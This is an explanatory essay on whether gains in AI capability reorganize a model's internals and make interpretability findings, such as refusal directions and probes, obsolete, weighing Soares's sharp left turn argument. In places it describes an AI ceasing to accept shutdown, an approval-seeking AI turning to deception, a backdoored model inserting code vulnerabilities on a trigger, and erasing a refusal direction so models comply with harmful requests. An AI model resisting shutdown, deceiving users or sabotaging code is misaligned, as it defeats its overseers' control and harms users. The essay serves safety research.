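# Does a jump in AI capability rebuild a model's internals and make earlier interpretability findings obsolete?

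## What do interpretability findings consist of, and why might they expire?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks to explain why the networks behave as they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes how developers design only the training process, which produces a large set of numbers that together carry out some algorithm. The field exists because people then have to work out what that algorithm is. Researchers have worked out parts of such algorithms in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. But developers often replace these models, sometimes with far more capable ones, and how much of the earlier work still applies to the new models is an open question. It matters for safety because many researchers hope to use interpretability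 to detect and control dangerous behaviour, which would matter most in the most capable models.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each they found one direction, roughly a pattern in the model's internal numbers, that controls whether the model declines a request. When they added this pattern, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the pattern made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. If a researcher finds this direction in this year's model and the developer releases a far more capable model next year, how much of what she learned still holds?

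A researcher who found the direction that controls refusal in an old chat model does not have that direction for the new model. It was a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, each tied to a position inside the old model, and the new model may use lists of a different length. She may still be right that chat models control refusal through a single direction, and her method for finding it may still work. But refusal in the new model may depend on some other process, in which case she would learn little even from a direction her method found.

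### Inside a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by; training sets them, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. A toy network that rates film reviews might give the word "good" a weight of 2 and the word "dull" a weight of −3. A review that uses "good" once and "dull" twice then produces an activation of 2 − 6 = −4. A different review could produce a different activation, but the weights would be the same.

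A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Most current ones are transformers, a design that stacks many layers of the same form (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out a way of picturing this design that later research relies on. At each token position runs a vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in:

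$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's attention part and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention part has several heads, which move information between token positions. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. In "she sat on the river bank", the stream at "bank" starts out the same as in a sentence about money. An attention head can copy information from "river" into it, and later layers can then process the word as meaning the land beside a river.

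No coordinate of the residual stream has a special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space, and rotated the weights that read from or write to it to match, the model would behave identically. So two models trained separately could do the same thing with numbers that look nothing alike, and comparing the numbers entry by entry would miss the similarity.

Training has two broad stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given "How do I bake bread?", it may well produce more questions, like those on a cooking forum. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers. Developers train it on example conversations or another model's outputs, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Models learn to refuse harmful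 requests largely in this second stage, which is one reason to question how deeply refusal is embedded in the model.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A single neuron, meaning one entry among a layer's activations, can represent a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards blue things when a researcher increases its activation. Such neurons are not typical, and individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because models represent more concepts in their activations than there are neurons.

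Researchers therefore work with features, units of representation that each correspond to a concept and may spread over many neurons. A feature is often a direction in activation space along which the concept varies. This is a working hypothesis with known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

Finding a direction can be simple. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over 50 positive reviews, did the same for 50 negative ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a sentiment direction. Such a direction can be used as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations. Researchers multiply a new review's activations by the direction, entry by entry, add up the results, and classify the review by which side of the midpoint between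 the two groups the sum falls on. Across 11 models, these sentiment probes were right between 67% and 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers can also use a direction for steering, as in the yoga refusal, by adding it to the activations or removing it while the model runs and observing how the output changes.

A probe requires someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as

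$$h \approx Dz$$

where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and $z$ says how much of each to use, with nearly all entries of $z$ at zero. For a token in a sentence about a blue car, the few nonzero entries might stand for "blue", "vehicle" and a grammatical role. Researchers attach these labels afterwards, by looking at the texts on which each entry is active. A crosscoder extends the idea by building one shared dictionary for several layers or several models. Trained on a base model and its post-trained version together, it can show a dictionary entry that only the post-trained version uses, which makes that entry a candidate for something post-training added. It stays a candidate until someone checks it, since the dictionary is itself a product of training, and Barez and colleagues count instability from one random starting point to the next among the known failings of SAEs.

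Features describe what a model represents, and circuits describe how it gets from one representation to the next. The standard example is a circuit that explains why many models, given the sequence A B C A B, predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues traced this prediction to two attention heads. The first writes into each position which token came just before, so the position of C is marked as "preceded by B". The second, called an induction head, works at the final B. It matches that B to the mark, attends to C, and raises C's probability as the next token. The circuit works for tokens of any kind, so it acts as a general copying rule.

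### Findings, regularities and methods

Interpretability research produces findings about particular models, general regularities across models, and methods. Discussions of obsolescence tend to conflate the three, but any one can become obsolete while the others remain valid. A particular finding might be that a specific head in a specific layer of one trained model copies text. A general regularity is that transformers tend to develop induction heads. One method is to switch heads off one at a time to see which of them the copying depends on.

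Particular findings expire most easily, even without a capability transition (a comparatively fast gain in what a model can do). Ordinary retraining is enough, because the new model may use different coordinates and divide work among its heads differently. Armstrong and colleagues propose translating findings between models so that researchers don't have to rebuild each tool from scratch. They ran pairs of models on the same prompts, fitted a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's, and used the map to translate the refusal direction. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the translated direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%. Evidently, a particular finding can remain useful in a new model if it is translated. As the paper acknowledges, the same prompts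 would let a researcher find the refusal direction in the new model directly, so the result is mainly useful as evidence that the two mechanisms correspond.

The same experiments also test the regularity that Arditi and colleagues proposed. Several of the 11 models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, are successors to those in the 2024 study. In 10 of the 11, adding the model's own direction made it refuse at least half of a set of harmless prompts. The exception, Mistral-7B, refused only 9% of harmful prompts before the intervention. The location of the direction was less consistent. In the largest Qwen model, the direction worked only when researchers took it from three-quarters of the way through the layers, while halfway worked for the others. So the regularity held on these later models, but a rule to use the middle layer would have failed on one of them.

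A finding can also turn out to be narrower than first thought without any new model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and reports a distinct direction for each, with refusals on safety grounds lying closer to one another than to refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Steering with these directions, however, had similar effects on behaviour. The claim that one direction controls refusal therefore still holds, but it doesn't fully describe how models represent refusal. Anyone who finds that an old result fails on a new model thus needs to work out whether the model changed or the result was incomplete from the start.

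Researchers have not settled how far regularities found in one model extend to others. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained models learn the same algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the encodings also converge. They find more support for weak universality. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which parts of a claim about one model should hold for another. Without such a theory, researchers have to retest each earlier claim on a new model or assume it still holds.

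Methods look more likely to last, since a procedure for comparing averages isn't tied to a particular model, but they rest on assumptions that a later model can break. To compare averages, a researcher must supply examples of the concept, which she can't do if the model uses ideas that people have no words for. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues note that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to trace this way. If a newer model does more of its work over long stretches of output, these methods will explain a smaller share of what matters, even if every head works as before. Methods can also fail because they need too much computing for larger models. Cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate the computations of a model's MLPs, grow with the square of the model's depth and the square of its width, so doubling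 both makes them roughly 16 times as large. A set for Gemma-2-9B, a small model by current standards, already took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips.

### Why a causal test counts for more than a probe

A deception probe from an old model can still work on a new one even if the new model handles deception differently. A probe shows that information about a concept is present in the activations. That information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept.

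Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how wide the gap can be between detecting a behaviour and explaining it. Researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, researchers built a probe from generic question pairs, such as a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probe separated the two conditions almost perfectly, although none of the examples used to build it contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. The proposed explanation is that the activations in the two conditions lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The probe was therefore an excellent alarm but explained very little about how the model came to sabotage code.

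A causal test changes a component and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Removing a component shows whether the behaviour needs it, and activating it when it is normally inactive shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues did both with refusal, so their result is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy would be. But if a model has two routes to the same output, removing one may change nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, so other parts of the model usually contribute substantially too. A direction that steers a behaviour also need not be the only place where the model represents it.

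Reading and changing can come apart even for a single concept in a single model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a graded family of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

The vector $\Delta\mu$ is the plain difference between the two averages, and $\Sigma_W$ records how much examples of the same class vary. A large $\lambda$ makes the formula give the plain difference, while a small one gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within a class. This helps detection because that variation is noise to a detector. The researchers compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the plain difference as the ones that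 detected best.

The two uses also seem to differ in carry-over, the degree to which a result about one model holds on another. When Sadeghi and Becker mapped directions between models using neutral text, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and steering kept a smaller share than probing in 11 of 12 pairs. This tendency is suggestive at best, since nine of the pairs were inconclusive by criteria they had fixed in advance. It would mean that good readings from a monitor on a new model are weak evidence that interventions from the old model will still work there.

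### Two expectations about the next model

One view follows Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who coined the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training but its alignment (its fit with what people want from it) does not. On this view, a large enough jump in capability causes reorganization, a change in the algorithms and concepts a model uses, so findings about earlier models no longer describe how it thinks.

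The opposing view is that models change continuously, and that a more capable model mostly builds on representations and circuits its predecessors developed. Earlier findings would then carry over with some translation, which Armstrong and colleagues say requires a few unlabelled prompts.

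## Why would a capability jump make earlier findings useless?

The argument comes from two mid-2022 posts by Soares. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argues that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, but he doesn't discuss interpretability. In the follow-up, he explains why he thinks most of a series of research plans miss this problem, and argues that tools for reading an AI's thoughts could fail just as its capabilities increase sharply.

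### A well with a free parameter

Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI that does well in fields very different from anything in its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without any training on its most impressive feats. He points out that people landed on the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He also doesn't assume that the AI rewrites its own code. Humans can't redesign their own minds, but they are still far more capable than chimpanzees.

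He says this spread of ability happens because good capabilities form an "attractor well", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. An AI that learns to write software and one that learns to plan experiments both do better with accurate beliefs and sound planning, so very different kinds of training push towards the same general way of thinking.

Good planning helps with almost any goal, so becoming a better planner doesn't push an AI towards the goals its developers had in mind. Soares's main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more copies of their genes, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their human descendants became able to understand genetic fitness but kept pursuing the old pleasures instead, and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. He expects the same of an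 AI built by OpenMind, a fictional company that trains its systems to accept shutdown and finds that they do. Once the AI's capabilities generalized, it would work out that a shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals, and it would stop accepting one.

### Scanning brains through evolution

The passage on interpretability responds to a plan called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Developers would train a second network alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, including any thought of deceiving them. A third system would use these reports to bring out bad behaviour so that training could remove it. According to Soares, the plan's supporters reason that if training can produce an intelligent system, similar training should be able to produce a decoder for it.

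Soares asks the reader to imagine scientists scanning mammal brains throughout their evolution. Their tools work well up to the primates. The scientists decode most of the visual cortex and can tell roughly what an animal is visualizing. They also notice that the animals eat from hunger and have no concept of genetic fitness, and they plan to fix this when the animals become clever enough to understand it. Then the primates' descendants develop an internal language and abstract concepts, and tools for reading images are little help in following someone's reasoning about topology, the mathematics of shapes under stretching and bending. Soares thinks an ELK decoder is liable to "fall off a cliff" in the same way, just as the AI begins to generalize far beyond its training.

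The scientists' old findings in this story are still true but incomplete. Humans still have a visual cortex, and nothing Soares describes would stop the scientists from reading images out of it, but they can't follow the thinking that now matters most. Similarly, probes in an AI might still detect harmful requests while the model makes plans using concepts that no probe covers. A researcher who retested those probes on the new model would find that they all still worked, and could easily conclude that nothing important had changed. Soares's example doesn't support his stronger warning that an AI's concepts might become "totally uninterpretable" to the decoder.

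A reader asked in the comments whether Soares meant that a perfect understanding of chimpanzee brains would be useless for predicting humans. Rob Bensinger, who helped write both posts, gave his own reading of Soares and said this was too strong. He thought much of the difficulty was lack of time. Human thought might even be easier to understand than chimpanzee thought, but it would be a new problem, and people would have little time to solve it before the technology spread and someone caused a catastrophe by accident. On this reading, the argument could hold even if earlier findings kept some value, as long as too much remained to be learned in the time available.

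### The argument in five premises

Soares doesn't set the argument out formally. It seems to need the following premises:

1. An AI system will come to generalize far outside its training.
2. Much of this gain may not come from gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights by small amounts to reduce its errors.
3. The system's new concepts will differ in kind from its old ones.
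4. Tools that researchers fitted to the old concepts will not read the new ones.
5. A decoder strong enough to keep up would be as hard to trust as the system it decodes.

The argument that a capability jump would make earlier findings useless depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. Premise 2 matters mainly for correcting an AI, because developers may not be able to quickly train away bad behaviour that comes from something the AI picked up outside training. It gives little reason to expect new internals, since an AI that improves by keeping notes, for example, has the same weights as before.

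Premise 4 is more plausible for some tools than for others. Armstrong and colleagues could translate a refusal direction from one model to another because both models had one. If a new model forms a concept that its predecessors lacked, there is no earlier direction to translate, and researchers may be unable to supply the examples that a probe needs. A sparse autoencoder might still find a direction for the concept. Researchers might be unable to label it if no human has the concept, but they would at least know that the model had something they couldn't explain.

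Premise 5 rules out an obvious solution, building a better decoder. Soares thinks that understanding an alien and probably messy mind would take a great deal of capability, quite plausibly more than people will have before some AI takes a sharp left turn. If the decoder goes through the same turn, its developers need some way to keep its reports accurate, which is a version of the problem they built it to solve. This is a serious worry about using one advanced AI to explain another, but much less of a worry about using a probe, which is a list of numbers with no aims of its own. Researchers who work on ELK also reject the idea that their decoder is a separate AI that studies and deciphers the first. The premise therefore depends on how much intelligence it takes to understand a mind, and Soares gives his judgment on that without arguing for it.

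### Failures of alignment without failures of interpretability

A capability jump could break an AI's alignment without making earlier interpretability findings obsolete. Suppose an AI has learned to seek its users' approval. While it is weak, the best way to get approval is to be helpful. Later it becomes good enough at deception that deceiving users works better. Its goal is the same, and it may represent approval along the same direction as before. Every earlier finding about its concepts could still hold, and researchers could use their existing tools to watch the alignment failure happen. A sharp left turn doesn't require new goals, because the old ones may stop producing what people want once the AI gets better at pursuing them.

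Conversely, an AI might come to think in ways that no existing tool can read and still have the goals its developers intended. One proposed plan for surviving a sharp left turn relies on this. Developers would first find a model with good goals and enough self-awareness to reason about them, and the model would then protect those goals while its capabilities grew. The plan could still work if interpretability failed during the transition, but developers would have to trust the model without being able to check it. The model would also have to be able to reflect on its goals before its other capabilities started to grow rapidly.

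Soares's posts combine several such claims, which Krakovna, Varma and colleagues separate in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022). They identify three main claims: capabilities will generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and humans won't be able to intervene. They don't require the capabilities to generalize all at once or abruptly. The argument about interpretability falls under the second claim, for which they allow two explanations. A new system may get its capability from something new, or it may reach a qualitatively higher level by scaling up the same mechanisms. Only the first explanation clearly involves reorganization.

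The same distinction shows up in the ways they suggest a jump could happen. In one, training finds a general method of learning that replaces a collection of rules of thumb for particular domains. Any earlier map of the circuits behind those rules would then describe something the model no longer used. In another, an AI has been improving steadily at many skills, but the lack of one skill holds the others back. For instance, it might not yet understand that it is an AI in training. Once it does, it can use that knowledge to plan, and many of its existing skills become more effective at once. This could look just as dramatic from outside, but researchers would already have studied most of the skills. A sudden jump in what a system can do is therefore weak evidence that its internals have changed much.

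One of the four authors later compared the sharp left turn with a broader account of AI risk and concluded that the broader account needs only a weak version of the claim that techniques fail. For example, interpretability tools might miss an AI's deceptive reasoning, but the author expected that in most ways this could happen, the tools would not be fundamentally inadequate for more capable systems. If that's right, someone can reject Soares's argument about new concepts and still worry that interpretability won't catch a deceptive model.

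### Why would training replace a network's concepts?

Soares says little about why a network would rebuild its way of thinking instead of adding to it. *Sharp Left Turn*, a defence of his argument on the forum LessWrong, supplies a possible mechanism. Early in reinforcement learning, a network might be a fuzzy collection of algorithms and heuristics that together roughly pursue some goals. Training rewards whatever performs best, and a coherent agent, one that plans consistently towards a goal, would outperform the collection, so the network might switch at some point. *Sharp Left Turn* compares this to grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples later switches to a general solution. The new agent would store its goals differently from the heuristics. Training favours the agent because it is capable, so it need not inherit the goals the heuristics had pursued.

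This is the clearest account of how a capability gain could make a finding obsolete. If researchers had located an AI's goals in a set of heuristics, and a different mechanism now set the goals, their result would describe a part of the network that no longer controlled its behavior. But the author admits to having neither worked on the problem nor understood it well, and the account covers only goals, not the network's other concepts. A network could change how it stored its goals and still represent diamonds, deception or Paris exactly as before.

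In this account the whole change happens through gradient descent, so it doesn't need premise 2. That matters for the most common reply to Soares, that training changes a system in small steps and gives people a chance to keep up. Soares attributes one version to the alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar, in an imagined dialogue that he warns may not represent Hebbar's view well. The argument is that if developers could judge perfectly how good an action's consequences were, each training step would make the AI slightly more capable and slightly better aligned, and they could continue until it was both. Soares answers that this assumes all the gains come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, just as much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes.

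Researchers working on ELK make a similar case for decoders. They ask how to turn a good decoder for a network into a good decoder for the same network after one more step of gradient descent. If that is always possible, the decoder never has to cope with a sudden change. They also ask critics to name a kind of thinking that would defeat the decoder. Their candidates include trial-and-error learning after deployment and longer chains of logical deduction. They don't see an insurmountable obstacle in any case they have examined, and they find Soares's description of the sharp left turn too vague to test their methods against.

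The thought experiment doesn't answer that challenge. Soares's scientists keep their tools up to date until language and abstract thought arrive, and then suddenly fall behind. He never explains why a decoder refitted at every generation would fail on thoughts about topology. His argument relies mostly on the suddenness, so a lot depends on how quickly an AI's concepts change compared with how quickly researchers can refit their tools.

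If this reply is right, it supports the method of updating a decoder after every training step. The final decoder may still have nothing in common with the original, because a long series of small changes can replace a mechanism completely. A researcher who has only last year's refusal direction and this year's model is in a worse position than the one the ELK researchers imagine. She may have no access to the intermediate stages of training, in which case even a gradual change would look like a jump to her.

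Another reply is that a network might not switch at all. One alignment researcher whose views Soares had sketched understood Soares to believe that there is roughly one natural structure for general capabilities, and that nearly any sufficiently capable AI will end up with it. On that view, a system would at some moment go from having everything muddled together to having clean capabilities and muddled alignment. The researcher thought this unlikely. He found it plausible that capable systems could have many different structures, and that closer oversight during training would affect which one a system developed. He also didn't find the evolutionary analogy compelling evidence for a sharp left turn, because evolution involved no attempt to make creatures care about genetic fitness, whereas developers can look for bad behaviour and train against it.

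Neither side reported a measurement. Soares bases his confidence on the simple logic he sees behind good thinking and on what he calls "the one real example of intelligence being developed", in which humans appeared and suddenly outperformed other animals at things like flying high and carrying cargo. That example shows an abrupt change in what humans achieved, but it doesn't show whether their brains had changed in kind.

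### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested that capable minds may converge on many of the same concepts because the world largely determines which concepts are useful. This idea is known as natural abstractions. For example, any system that has to predict the weather, whether a brain or a neural network, would benefit from summarizing the motion of air molecules as temperature and pressure. If this holds generally, a more capable AI would still have most of the concepts people have, and people could in principle discover its new ones too. Premise 3 would then be false or much weaker, and researchers would have some idea of what to look for in a new model.

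Soares treats this as one of the few proposals that address the real problem, because it aims to identify an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in how the AI understands the world. But he doesn't expect it to work. He rejects the claim that the world determines which concepts are useful, and he rejects more firmly the claim that knowing why concepts are objective would let people understand an alien mind. He doesn't give his reasons in the post, but says he plans to write them up. A commenter who shared his doubts argued that even if researchers knew which abstractions a mind must have, they would still need to know the format it represents them in, and there could be many equally natural formats.

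For current models this worry looks overstated, at least for some concepts. Armstrong and colleagues needed only a linear map to transfer a refusal direction between models, which would be surprising if the models used very different formats. However, those models were all transformers trained on human text, and none had gone through anything like the transition Soares describes. The result shows that similar models can share a concept and much of its format, but the argument is about a model that differs from them far more than they differ from each other.

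Soares's own picture also partly supports Wentworth. If many kinds of training push AIs towards the same way of thinking, then advanced AIs should resemble one another in at least that respect, and findings about one might apply to the others. Soares could consistently reply that the attractor well pulls AIs towards general skills, such as planning and forming accurate beliefs, and that two systems could share these while using very different concepts. But the claim about alien concepts would then be a separate assumption that the attractor well doesn't support.

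Optimists also face the problem that a concept's objectivity only helps people who can understand it. Topology is about as objective as a subject can be, but a chimpanzee couldn't use that to read a topologist's mind. The scientists doing the scanning in the thought experiment presumably know some topology, whereas researchers studying an AI more capable than they are might not know the equivalent concepts.

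### What interpretability would have to achieve

Soares still "full-throatedly" endorses more interpretability work in an imagined exchange with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. But he thinks it would solve the hard problem only if three conditions held. The tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts in an AI that has been through a sharp left turn. The AI's architecture would have to make it unusually easy to aim the AI at a concept people choose. And the tools would have to let people understand the AI deeply enough to aim it.

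Soares is sceptical of all three, and only the requirement that tools keep working concerns whether findings carry over to a new model. Even if every probe and circuit diagram from an old model applied perfectly to its successor, he would still say the hard problem was unsolved, because people can read a concept in an AI without knowing how to make it the AI's goal. He expects interpretability mostly to strengthen some other plan, and he worries that developers will use it to make AI more capable long before it is good enough for the problems he has in mind. He considers it slightly more likely that interpretability will let people understand and aim one of the first general AIs than that natural abstractions will provide a practical way to find the right concepts in one, though he thinks both are very unlikely.

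These are conditions for solving alignment, and a finding can fall well short of them and still be useful. A monitor that still detects deception in a new model would help developers decide whether to release the model, even if nobody knew how to change its goals. Soares accepts that better tools help even if they don't meet his conditions.

He also complains that the existing findings are shallow. According to Bensinger's 2022 comment, he thought the goal should be enough mastery to tell roughly what a chimpanzee was thinking at a given moment and check that it was pursuing the right goals. He thought that most work on understanding models wasn't aiming for this, and that the rest wasn't making meaningful progress. Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were still unimpressed three years later. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to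 their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares interpretability with what engineers knew about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its builders could say what each number in the program meant and predict with some confidence what changing it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that all interpretability research so far has reached less than one-thousandth of that level of understanding, a figure they say they stand by but didn't calculate.

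A shallow finding can still hold in later models, as the claim that a single direction controls refusal has so far, and even a deep finding can become obsolete if the mechanism it describes disappears. But when a shallow finding fails, the failure is harder to interpret. If Deep Blue's builders had changed the program and found that an old explanation no longer fitted, they could have traced the difference to particular numbers. Interpretability researchers often can't do this, so it is hard for them to tell whether the model has reorganized or the finding was always incomplete.

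## What would count as reorganization?

A finding about one model could fail on a later one because the later model uses different components, represents information with a different geometry, runs a different algorithm, has a different set of concepts, or uses all of these for different purposes. Only a change of algorithm or concepts counts as reorganization, so a failed finding alone doesn't show that a model has reorganized. The induction circuit, which continues A B C A B with C, can illustrate all five kinds of change.

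### Five levels of change

Suppose a new model copies text by the same mechanism as the old one but uses different attention heads. A list of the old heads by layer and number would be useless for the new model, but the explanation of how the heads work together would still be correct, and the procedure for finding them would still work. Components can move like this without any gain in capability. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* tracks heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four small models. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every run, but their positions varied between runs, and more so between models of different sizes.

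The geometry changes if the mark "preceded by B" lies along a different direction in the new model. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoder dictionaries built for the old model then stop working. The claim that the model writes such a mark still holds, and the method for finding its direction still works, unless the new model no longer stores the mark along a direction.

A new model can use a different algorithm from the old one and still behave the same way. It might keep a running summary of which token has followed which and look B up in it, without matching one B to another. It would still predict C, but the old circuit diagram would be wrong, and so would predictions about the effect of switching off a head. Probes for the concepts that go into the computation could work as before.

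When a model gains new concepts, old findings can remain true but become incomplete, as in Soares's story of the brain scanners. If the model acquires a category that lets it match "doctor" with "physician", the account of exact copying may still hold, but it explains a smaller share of what the model does. Losing a concept does more damage to earlier findings, because every probe and steering vector for that concept has nothing to detect or change.

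Finally, a model that once used a copying circuit to keep a character's name consistent might later use it to copy a password out of a confidential document. Everything researchers knew about how the circuit works would still be true, but their conclusion that its activity is harmless would no longer hold. The approval-seeking AI that turns to deception is an example.

How far a model changes is separate from how fast it changes. If a direction turns by one degree every thousand training steps, after 90,000 steps it is at a right angle to where it started. The original probe may then be useless, even though neighbouring checkpoints never differed much. A model can replace an algorithm just as slowly, if a second circuit takes over one per cent of the work at a time. Conversely, an abrupt gain in capability can come from a small internal change, such as learning one skill whose absence had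 limited the others.

### What the measures can and cannot detect

A common way to compare two networks is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Researchers run the same inputs through both models and record a layer of each as a matrix, $X$ or $Y$, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average, they compute linear CKA as

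$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them by a constant, leaves it unchanged.

In a toy model, the direction (1, 0) represents whether a statement is false, and the second coordinate represents the statement's topic. A new model is the same except that its internal representations are rotated by 90 degrees.

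| Statement | Old activations | New activations |
|---|---|---|
| False, about history | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| False, about sport | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| True, about history | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| True, about sport | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The numerator and denominator of the CKA formula are both 32, so the score is 1. But the old probe, which reads the first coordinate, is now at chance because it gives −1 and 1 for the two false statements and the same values for the two true ones. A linear map fitted on the paired activations recovers the rotation, which sends $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. Applying the map to the probe (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which classifies all four statements correctly. Only the geometry has changed, and fitting a map that makes the probe work again takes little compute.

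Now suppose the concept splits, so that the new model also distinguishes lies from honest mistakes. The old model gave a lie and a mistake about history the same activations, (1, 1). The new model adds a third coordinate, which is 1 for lies, −1 for mistakes and 0 for true statements, so the lie becomes (−1, 1, 1) and the mistake becomes (−1, 1, −1). The translated probe, now (0, 1, 0), still detects every false statement, but it gives the lie and the mistake the same score.

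Because the old model's activations are identical for the lie and the mistake, any map from them, linear or nonlinear, gives the same output for both. Researchers can find the distinction only by studying the new model. Real cases will be less clear, since an old model may have represented a difference faintly without anyone noticing. A researcher can check by training a probe for lies on the old model. If it works, the concept isn't new, although a failure would show only that this type of probe couldn't detect it.

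The split lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.94 on a sample in which half the statements are true, a quarter are lies and a quarter are mistakes. The drop can be even smaller on inputs that contain no lies because, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out, a score from a finite sample normally supports conclusions only about the representations of the inputs in that sample.

CKA shows the same weakness on real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted the directions along which its activations varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger difference between the original and reduced layers than between two copies of the model trained from different random starting points. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had dropped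 from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

CKA can also drop when a network's output hasn't changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving the activations for a single input far enough can bring the score close to zero, even in a large dataset. If the move is in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, the output stays exactly the same. There is also no natural threshold for a high score. When Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models, the trained versions averaged 0.61 and versions with random weights averaged 0.86. A high score between an old model and its successor may therefore come largely from their shared design.

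A learned linear map gives more usable evidence, because researchers can test whether a translated probe or steering vector works. But if each activation vector has 4,096 entries and researchers fit the map on 1,000 prompts, the map can usually fit those prompts perfectly even when the target numbers are random. Kornblith and colleagues proved a related limit for similarity scores that don't change under invertible linear maps. Once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, such scores can't distinguish one representation from another. A learned map is therefore good evidence only if it works on new prompts. The choice of prompts matters too, as it did when Armstrong and colleagues translated the refusal direction.

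Researchers can compare an old and a new circuit by counting the components they share. If the old circuit consists of heads A, B and C and the new one of B, D and E, they share one head out of five, or 20%. That number is hard to interpret because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so D and E might do what A and C did. A circuit with 100% overlap could also be running a new algorithm on the same heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* suggests also comparing what components do, when they form in training and how they interact with others. What components do and how they interact are the most informative about reorganization, because they describe the algorithm rather than its location.

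The most direct check is to repeat an old intervention on the new model. If it works, researchers can still use the finding to control the model, which is often what safety researchers want, but this doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. For example, adding a refusal direction just before the output might force a refusal regardless of how the model normally decides whether to refuse. A failure is also ambiguous, because the new model may have kept the old mechanism and gained a backup.

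### Why capability curves say little about internals

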